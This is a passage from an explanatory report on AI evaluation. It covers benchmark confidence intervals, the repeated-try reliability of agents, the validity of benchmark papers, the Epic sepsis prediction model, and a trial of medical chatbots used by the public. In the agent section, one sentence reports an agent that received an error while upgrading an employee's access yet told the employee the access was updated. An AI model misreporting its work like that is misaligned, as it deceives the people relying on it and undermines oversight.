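For p = 0.97 and n = 544, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 544) ≈ 0.0073, or 0.73 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so it is 97% ± 1.4 points. Kelly and colleagues give ±1.5 to ±1.7 points for the top five models, using a method that accounts for similarity between questions in the same family.

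The consistency score is much less precise because it is based on only 136 families. At a score of 86%, the standard error is about 3 points and the interval is ±5.8 points. The intervals for GPT-6.2 Astra (92.4%) and the runner-up, GPT-6.2 Sol (86.9%), overlap. Comparing the two models family by family could separate them better, since both answered the same questions. Asking each question 60 times instead of six would narrow the intervals only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Halving the interval would take about four times as many families.

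### Agents that repeat a task

An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using software tools. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as refunding an order, changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each task came with company rules, a working database and a simulated customer who gave some facts only when asked. A program then checked the database, so an agent got no credit for a polite reply if the refund was missing or it had changed the wrong record. Each model attempted every task 20 times, each time starting from a fresh copy of the database.

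| Model | Average success on one try | Tasks completed on all 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |

The average scores of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are too close to tell apart. Yet GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on nearly half of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on fewer than one in five. The table implies that GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 21% of the time on its other tasks, and Kimi-K3 about 48%. A company that can check results and retry might do well with Kimi-K3, but one that cannot would be much better off with GPT-6 Astra.

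The agents did not always report their failures. In one case, an agent tried to upgrade an employee's access to a system and received an error message, but told the employee that it had updated the access.

Whether reliability is improving depends partly on how researchers define it. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on two agent benchmarks and found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of model releases. But on Humanity's First Exam, the share of families with all 16 tries right rose from 54.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 86.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The exam's score goes up whenever a model gets more answers right, whereas Rabanser and colleagues also give full marks for consistency to a model that always fails a task. They add that the reliability an agent needs depends on its autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews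 its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

### How well benchmark papers support their claims

Few benchmark papers examine their own scores this closely. The review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, an AI model screened them down to 522, and experts made the final selection. The experts then looked for weaknesses at four points:

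- **Definition.** About 78% of the papers define what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions are contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning.
- **Task.** Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. At least 27% include material that the researchers chose because it was easy to obtain.
- **Metric.** About 81% score at least some answers by exact match with a key, and few use statistics to compare models.
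- **Claim.** Many papers offer no evidence of construct validity. About a third compare models with people, and slightly fewer compare the test with a more realistic setting.

GSM8K is a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for that subject, but they want more evidence before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning. Models also do worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals were in their training data.

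The review recommends eight practices: defining the ability, measuring only that ability, choosing representative questions, acknowledging the limits of reused data, preparing for contamination, comparing models statistically, analysing the errors, and explaining why the test is relevant. Humanity's First Exam does well on these criteria. Its questions are new, 432 of the 544 remain private, and Kelly and colleagues report confidence intervals and study the errors in detail. It falls short mainly on representativeness, because the researchers looked for questions that models fail rather than ones that reflect everyday use.

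The review's percentages describe what papers report, and a benchmark can be valid even if its paper never argues that it is. The experts also had to make difficult judgments. When two of them read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Ranking models with an imperfect test

A benchmark can give misleading percentages and still put models in the right order. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) defends using benchmarks to rank models, with the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A model's error rate on ImageNet is a poor guide to its error rate on other collections, but models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on the others, which is enough to track progress in the field.

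Rankings can also stay much the same when individual results are noisy. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of single test runs gave the same verdict on all three repeats. Yet a separate set of tasks put more than nine in ten pairs of models in the same order as the public set did. On Humanity's First Exam, ranking the 18 models by single tries instead of by consistency would swap only two neighbouring pairs. Someone who only wanted to rank the models could have skipped the repeats on that exam, but not in the study by Li and colleagues.

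The defence is weakest when models have similar scores. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models on several tests of harmful output. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks across tests, while those in the middle changed rank. Buyers are more likely to need a benchmark for choosing between similar models than for avoiding the worst one.

A ranking on one ability may also not hold for another. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put agents through simulated workdays with colleagues played by other models. A general index of AI capability correlated strongly with the agents' performance on most of the checks (0.87), but only weakly with whether they kept confidences (0.30). An agent can also rank first without being good enough to use. The best agent completed 68.2% of its workdays successfully on a single run, but only 50.0%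 on all three runs.

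## A sepsis warning system in American hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the body's organs begin to fail. More than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year, and at least 350,000 adults with sepsis die in hospital or leave for hospice care, according to Halamka and Cerrato's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022). Prompt antibiotic treatment improves the odds of survival, but the early signs, such as a fever or a fast heartbeat, also occur in many milder illnesses. Doctors often cannot be sure that a patient has sepsis until afterwards, as the physician Karandeep Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

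Epic Systems sells the software in which many American hospitals keep their patients' records. The software includes the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, based on entries such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines. An alert appears when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen. Epic released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1, according to Epic figures in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) write in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the model may be the most widely used machine-learning model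 in health care.

### Version 1 and the clues that doctors leave

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model, based on data from three sites. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. They found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

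At the hospital's threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Of these, 843 (12%) involved patients with sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Most of those 843 patients were already getting timely antibiotics. An alert could have helped the other 183 most, and there was about one of them for every 38 patients flagged.

Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, says that Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic had not miscalculated. It had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals bill in different ways. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore predicted when clinicians would recognise sepsis, but an alert is meant to reach them before they recognise it.

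Version 1 made this worse by using antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order goes into the record, and the patient's score rises. In a study of old records this looks like a successful prediction, but the doctor learns nothing from the alert. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They took each patient's highest score before a cutoff and varied the cutoff. In the last row of the table, the cutoff is the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

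| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order that suggested clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria. Most of the model's apparent skill came from scores it produced after the order.

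Copying is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though. The record also contains less information earlier in a stay, so any model would do worse. Kamran and colleagues tested this with a simple model of their own that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The lack of early data may therefore explain more than half of the drop between the last two rows. The figure of 0.47 may also slightly understate the model's performance. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days, which left more time for a high score, while half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours.

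News reports of these numbers can also mislead. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes the AUROC of 0.87 as correctly identifying a high-risk patient 87% of the time. An AUROC of 0.87 means that if one patient with sepsis and one without are picked at random, the model has an 87% chance of giving the higher risk score to the one with sepsis. The model flagged 79% of sepsis patients, and only 16% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

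The system also fell short of Epic's figures at hospitals outside Michigan. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined three studies of version 1 that covered 11 sites and more than 900,000 patients. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

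Patel and colleagues attribute 99.7% of the variation between sites to real differences rather than chance. With samples this large, chance could hardly have explained much, so the range from 0.54 to 0.72 is more informative than the percentage. The confidence interval is also easy to misread because it describes the average across sites. A hospital needs the prediction interval, which is the much wider range of results to expect at the next site. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) gives both for 22 studies of sepsis models from various developers. The confidence interval for the average AUROC is 0.90 to 0.95, and the prediction interval is 0.69 to 0.99.

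Nine of the 11 sites came from a single study, which looked for reasons for the variation. Version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56. In the two where fewer than 5% did, it was 0.72. The base rate does not affect an AUROC, but a hospital with a lot of sepsis usually also has very sick patients without sepsis, who are harder to tell apart from those who have it.

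### Version 2 in four health systems

Version 2 is a different kind of model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens around the time clinicians order a culture and start antibiotics. Hospitals can also retrain version 2 on their own past patients.

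Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had retrained the model locally. They kept version 1 running in the background after switching their alerts to version 2, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

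| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alarms that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

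Michigan's 13% follows from the other figures in its column. The sensitivity is 0.60, the base rate is 0.041 and the specificity is 0.83, so:

positive predictive value = (0.60 × 0.041) ÷ (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 ÷ 0.1876 ≈ 0.13

In 10,000 visits, about 410 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 246 of them. It also flags about 1,630 of the 9,590 patients who don't have sepsis. Sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, so a smaller share of MetroHealth's alarms are correct, even though it has the best AUROC of the four.

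Using the study's overall sepsis rate for Michigan, 5.9%, in this calculation gives 18% instead of 13%. The results differ because the researchers excluded some sepsis patients. On Epic's advice, they ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, because such scores are unreliable. Patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour then had no usable score, so the researchers left them out. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases in time, not 60%. Counted the same way, it caught about 51% in Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth.

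The thresholds vary even more than the AUROCs. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of cases in a hospital whose patients resembled Michigan's. If a hospital with patients like Emory's used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would get many avoidable false alarms. The score is not a probability, and the same score can mean different things in different hospitals.

The timing of sepsis is part of the explanation. At Emory, 72% of cases started in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Sepsis is harder to predict when it develops later, in a patient already in hospital for something else. Michigan and Oregon are also referral centres for complicated cases, while the other two systems treat a broader mix of patients.

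There is a good case for version 2. On the same patients, it did better than version 1 at every site, on every measure and at every threshold. Version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alarms were correct. Epic's own figures for version 2, from 0.83 to 0.86, were also close to what outside researchers found, unlike its figures for version 1. Version 2 also seems to depend less on clinicians. When Wong and colleagues used only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning time before that first order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

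Two features of the study could make the model look better than it is. Sepsis-3 includes only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so a case that both the model and the doctors missed does not count as a miss. The alerts were also live, so an alert may have led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders help the patient qualify as a sepsis case, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, so this effect was probably small. But the hospitals had already been using version 1 alerts, so the earlier rates may have included the same effect.

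It is less clear how much of the improvement came from local training, since none of the four systems ran an untrained version 2 alongside its trained one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the untrained version at three Boston-area hospitals, which is within the range of the four trained systems. Patients and methods differed, so this does not show that training is useless, but version 2 may be a better model even without local training.

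### How the analyst's choices change the result

Most of the figures so far count each hospital visit once. If a patient's score reaches the threshold at any time before sepsis begins, the visit counts as one correct alarm, no matter how early. Wong and colleagues also judged every score by whether sepsis began within the next four hours. By that standard, only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were correct. Staff would have to respond to 24 to 69 such scores to find one patient who was about to develop sepsis.

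To see why the gap is so large, suppose that a patient's score stays above the threshold for the 24 hours before sepsis begins. Counting by visit gives one correct alarm and no false ones. Counting by score, with a new score every 15 minutes, gives 96 alarms, and the first 80 are false because only the last 16 fall within four hours of sepsis. A patient who scores high for a day but never develops sepsis adds one false alarm when counting by visit and 96 when counting by score.

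The share of correct scores also depends on the time horizon. At Michigan, it was 2% over four hours, 3% over 12 hours and 13% over the rest of the stay. The relevant figure depends on how a hospital uses the alerts, so none of these is the model's true accuracy. The 13% is relevant if an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay. If an alert calls a nurse to the bedside at once, the 2% is closer, although no hospital would show staff a new alert every 15 minutes.

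Hospitals usually mute repeated alerts for some hours. Wong and colleagues found that muting them for eight hours greatly reduced their number, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. Tuttle and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.86 by visit and 0.62 by individual score. When they simulated muting on the same data, the AUROC was 0.53, little better than guessing. They suggest that an early false alarm can mute a later, correct one.

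Tuttle and colleagues' AUROC of 0.62 is much lower than the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found for individual scores. One likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Most sepsis began in the first 12 hours, when scores also tended to be high. Pooling all hours can therefore raise a model's AUROC even if the model cannot tell which of two newly arrived patients is in danger.

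An analyst also has to decide who had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 visits in 2024 at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system, in and around Boston. Clinicians could not see the scores. The researchers graded the same scores against three common definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Correct alarms at a balanced threshold |
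|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |

The model had the highest AUROC under SEP-1, but the largest share of correct alarms under Sepsis-3, which counts more than twice as many patients as having sepsis. A vendor quoting the AUROC of 0.94 and a critic quoting the 5.9% share of correct alarms would both be honest. Details within a single definition matter too. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance within and across methods* (2024) applied variants of Sepsis-3 to intensive care records and found that the number of admissions available to train a model ranged from 737 to 1,861.

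Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test on which version 1 had done badly. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when the cutoff was the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotics. They conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. In their version of Sepsis-3, sepsis begins at the first culture or antibiotic order, so the main analysis had already left out nearly all the later scores of patients with sepsis. Excluding scores after that point again could hardly change the result. Excluding scores after a lactate order is a more informative test because that order does not mark the start of sepsis. The drop to 0.75 may still overstate how much the model depends on doctors. Another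 measure, which tends to rise with the base rate, went up from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time, which suggests that the mix of patients in the comparison had also changed. In the four systems of Wong and colleagues, the same cut-off lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.02. Version 2 clearly depends less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did at Michigan, but it is unclear how much less.

### Whether the alerts help patients

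An accurate alert is useless if it comes too late or nobody acts on it. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, followed version 1 of the model through 145,885 emergency visits at two public hospitals in Houston in 2023. The software raised an alert in 7,183 visits, and in 31% of those the patient had sepsis at some point. Only 7.6% of the alerts came in the six hours before sepsis began. When a patient had both an alert and sepsis, the sepsis came first half the time, and the median warning was zero minutes. The software never raised an alert for another 3,180 patients with sepsis. Ostermayer and colleagues could not measure patient outcomes, but alerts with this timing had little chance of changing them.

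The best evidence of a benefit comes from a 2019 randomised trial in MetroHealth's emergency department, reported in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). For 285 patients, the system showed clinicians a flag and notified a pharmacist when Epic's model predicted sepsis. For another 313, it hid the alerts. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5. Clinicians did not use more antibiotics overall, which is a common concern when a system gives false alarms.

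The trial must have used version 1 of the model, since version 2 did not exist yet. A model that did poorly in most outside tests may therefore still have helped patients, at least in one place. But the trial tested the whole arrangement, including the pharmacist. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, the director calls the alert only the first step in a team effort and says the trial ended early because the new workflow was so effective. Trials that stop early on good results tend to overstate the benefit, and this one had only 598 patients in one department, so its result is a better reason to run a larger trial than to expect the same gain elsewhere.

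Epic responds to criticism of the model by citing patient outcomes. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that hospitals had cut the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The 40-minute figure matches the result of the MetroHealth trial. The 44% figure comes from a study that compared one hospital before and after it introduced alerts, which Dutta and colleagues consider highly vulnerable to bias. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that is watching more closely for sepsis will also record more mild cases. Suppose that 20 of 100 recorded patients die in the first year. The next year, the hospital records 100 similar cases, again with 20 deaths, plus 50 milder cases with one death. The death rate falls from 20% to 14%, although the hospital has not saved any more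 patients.

One hospital group customised an Epic-based alert and studied 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis. The alert came before the first antibiotic order in 78% of cases, but doctors did not order antibiotics any sooner, according to *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis*, a conference abstract. A rival system, TREWS, has a more promising record. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that fewer patients died when clinicians confirmed TREWS alerts within three hours. But those quick responses were not assigned at random, and clinicians may respond faster to some kinds of patients than to others.

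Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured the effect of version 2 on patients. Its better accuracy makes a benefit more plausible, because staff have fewer false alarms to deal with for each real one, but accuracy is not a measure of how many lives the alerts save, if any.

### What a hospital has to check for itself

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently before clinicians see its scores, to budget for a full local study and continued monitoring, and to consider retraining it on their own patients. In the Boston study, staff first matched each of the model's inputs to the way their hospitals record it. They trained the model on about 250,000 past visits, then ran it silently for more than five months. They wrote database queries to find the patients who met each definition of sepsis, and checked the queries against 35 patients' records. They had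 to do all this before they could compare thresholds and calculate how many patients staff would have to assess to find one with sepsis.

Large university systems have the analysts and patients needed to retrain the model and check its performance locally, but a small hospital may have neither. Most published results come from the large systems. Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits for retraining version 2. The Boston study included two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, and together they had 11,215 visits in five and a half months. A hospital with half that many visits would need nearly three years to collect 35,000. The two hospitals had a combined 102 sepsis cases under the Sepsis-3 definition. If one of them had 51 cases and the model caught 60%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 73%, too wide to show whether the model was doing better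 or worse than elsewhere.

Small hospitals could pool their results. The four hospital systems that Wong and colleagues studied each ran the same analysis on their own data and shared only the results, so no patient's record left its hospital. A small hospital can also easily count how many patients would trigger an alert, because it doesn't need to know which of them have sepsis. In Boston, a threshold of 9 would have flagged 21% of all visits. A hospital could find out whether its staff could cope with that many by running the system for a few weeks with the alerts hidden from them.

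Hospitals have to test a warning system silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, before they turn the alerts on, because it is difficult to go back to silent testing afterward. The four health systems already relied on Epic's alerts for patient care, so Wong and colleagues could not turn them off to test both versions silently. Once alerts are live, they can change when doctors order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help determine which patients count as having sepsis.

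## Medical chatbots in the hands of the public

People who ask a chatbot for medical advice usually have no medical training, and they have to decide what to tell it and whether to believe the reply. Nurses and doctors who receive a sepsis alert can examine the patient before they act on it. One in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to surveys cited by Bean, Payne and colleagues in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Language models do well on medical licensing exams, but Bean, an Oxford researcher who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, wanted to know whether people make better decisions with a chatbot's help.

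### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person at home with symptoms caused by anything from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

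The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to respond to one or two medical scenarios as if the illness were their own. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

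On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. In every group that used a chatbot, people named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, that ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Bean and colleagues write in a summary on an Oxford website that people are "better off" with online searches or their own judgment. The trial supports this for naming the condition but not for choosing care, which probably matters more to a patient. With 600 answers in each group, the margin of error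 on a difference is about six percentage points, so chatbots could still have made that choice slightly better or worse.

The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% also exaggerates how much worse people did than the models. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that listed several conditions had more chances to be right than participants, who named only 1.33 on average. The choice of care is a fairer comparison because both models and people had to pick one option. Accuracy there fell from 56.3% to about 43%, a smaller but still large drop.

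### Where the right answers were lost

The researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before the model's reply and how much after it.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

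The first drop, of about 26 points on average, came largely from what users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the illness, and another recommended the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK.

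Two people given the scenario about bleeding on the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with bright light. One also mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and the chatbot correctly sent that person to emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. A sudden onset is an important clue, so there was a reason to treat the two messages differently. But someone with no medical training can't be expected to know that this detail matters, and a doctor would have asked how the headache started.

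The second drop was at least as large. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but users named one in their final answers at most half as often. The models typically suggested about two conditions, and only 34.0% of their suggestions were right. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were right, which is hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

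The second drop limits how much a more knowledgeable model would help. Suppose a new model mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, but users still included it in their answers in only half of those conversations. They would be right in about 48% of cases, roughly the level of the control group, which used search engines. For users to do much better, the model would also have to make clear which of its suggestions to take seriously.

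### Exam questions and simulated patients

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers usually rely on cheaper tests. Bean and colleagues checked whether two of these tests could have predicted their result.

The first was MedQA, a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers picked out 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios and compared each model's score on them with the results of the people who had used that model. The models mostly scored above the approximate pass mark of 60%. But in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Exam scores and users' results were largely uncorrelated. Some of that may be noise, because some conditions had few questions. Only ten were about bleeding on the brain and only six about tinnitus,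 so a single lucky guess would move a model's tinnitus score by 17 points.

For the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with simulated users. They gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three chatbots ten times per scenario. These simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right care in 57.3%. But 60.7% is still far below the 94.9% that the models achieved alone, so the simulation reproduced part of the drop seen with real people.

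The simulated patients were much worse at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. When they scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another at choosing the right care, real people scored only two to three points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people given the same scenario asked different questions, left out different symptoms and reached different decisions.

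A newer model than GPT-4o might play a patient better, but studies from 2026 still find problems. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) reports that many models sound too formal and lack individual personality when they play patients, though a more elaborate set-up improved them. *PSI-Bench* (2026) documents differences between simulated and real patients with depression. A simulated user can also learn from recordings of real conversations, but *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) raises the possibility that the choice of recordings affects the conclusions about the chatbot being tested.

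Developers still use simulated patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care, used GPT-5.2 for one of the tools, the simulated patient and an automated judge. People also rated 40 of the cases, but these too were conversations with a simulated patient. A model may interpret messages from another copy of itself more accurately than those from a worried person typing on a phone. Such tests are useful for finding faults early, though, because a chatbot that fails with a clear and patient simulated user is unlikely to do better with a real one.

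### Old models, healthy participants, ten scenarios

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and several generations of models have appeared since. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound on what models can do. The control group is also out of date, because search engines rarely showed AI-written summaries in 2024, and people who use their usual sources today would see many more of them.

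The participants were not ill. They received £2.25 each for deciding what to do about symptoms they had only read about. A person in pain may do worse than they did because fear makes it hard to think clearly, or better because they try harder and can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether it hurts to press on the stomach. The trial can't show which effect is larger.

The number of scenarios is a more serious limit than the number of participants. The confidence intervals show how much the results might change with other participants, but not with other illnesses. All ten scenarios describe symptoms that a person can put into ordinary words, and most involve common conditions. A chatbot might add more when the illness is rare and a search engine helps less.

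Within these limits, the trial was careful. The researchers published their plan for the human experiment in advance, and similar numbers of people dropped out of each group. The trial is good evidence that those three chatbots did not help people much with those ten problems. The size of the gap, the wrong emergency number and the failure to ask about a sudden headache may be specific to models of that period.

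A model needs to be tested together with its users, however new it is. A score for the model alone doesn't measure what people will tell it or what they will do with its reply, and either can change when the model changes. Such a score can also mislead when the users are experts. In a study that Bean and colleagues cite, doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

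### Newer models tested without users

In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the Oxford researchers answers the objection that the models were old by citing studies that suggest newer ones have the same problems. Two studies from February 2026 do give reason for concern. In one, *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) ran 22 ChatGPT models ten times each on 45 written cases, asking them to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Newer models were not better overall, although those that reason before answering had improved at recognising cases that needed only self-care.

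The other study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, examined ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers presented 60 written cases in 16 versions each. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but it rated 52% of the emergency cases as less urgent than they were. For example, in cases describing a dangerous complication of diabetes, it recommended seeking care within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change if the text mentioned friends or relatives who played down the symptoms.

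*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes how much of this is due to the model. Language models wrote 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction, including one about the diabetic complication, and the researchers tested newer models on them in different formats. Average accuracy across five models was 63.6% in one format and 70.1% in another. In one comparison, Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 correct answers out of 25 to 25 out of 25. Fixed options can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it would be in conversation. This may also apply to the 56.3% in the Oxford study, where the models had to pick one of five options.

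None of these studies included a person who had to decide what to type or what to do next, so they cannot show whether the gap between a model and its users has narrowed.

### Real people with real symptoms

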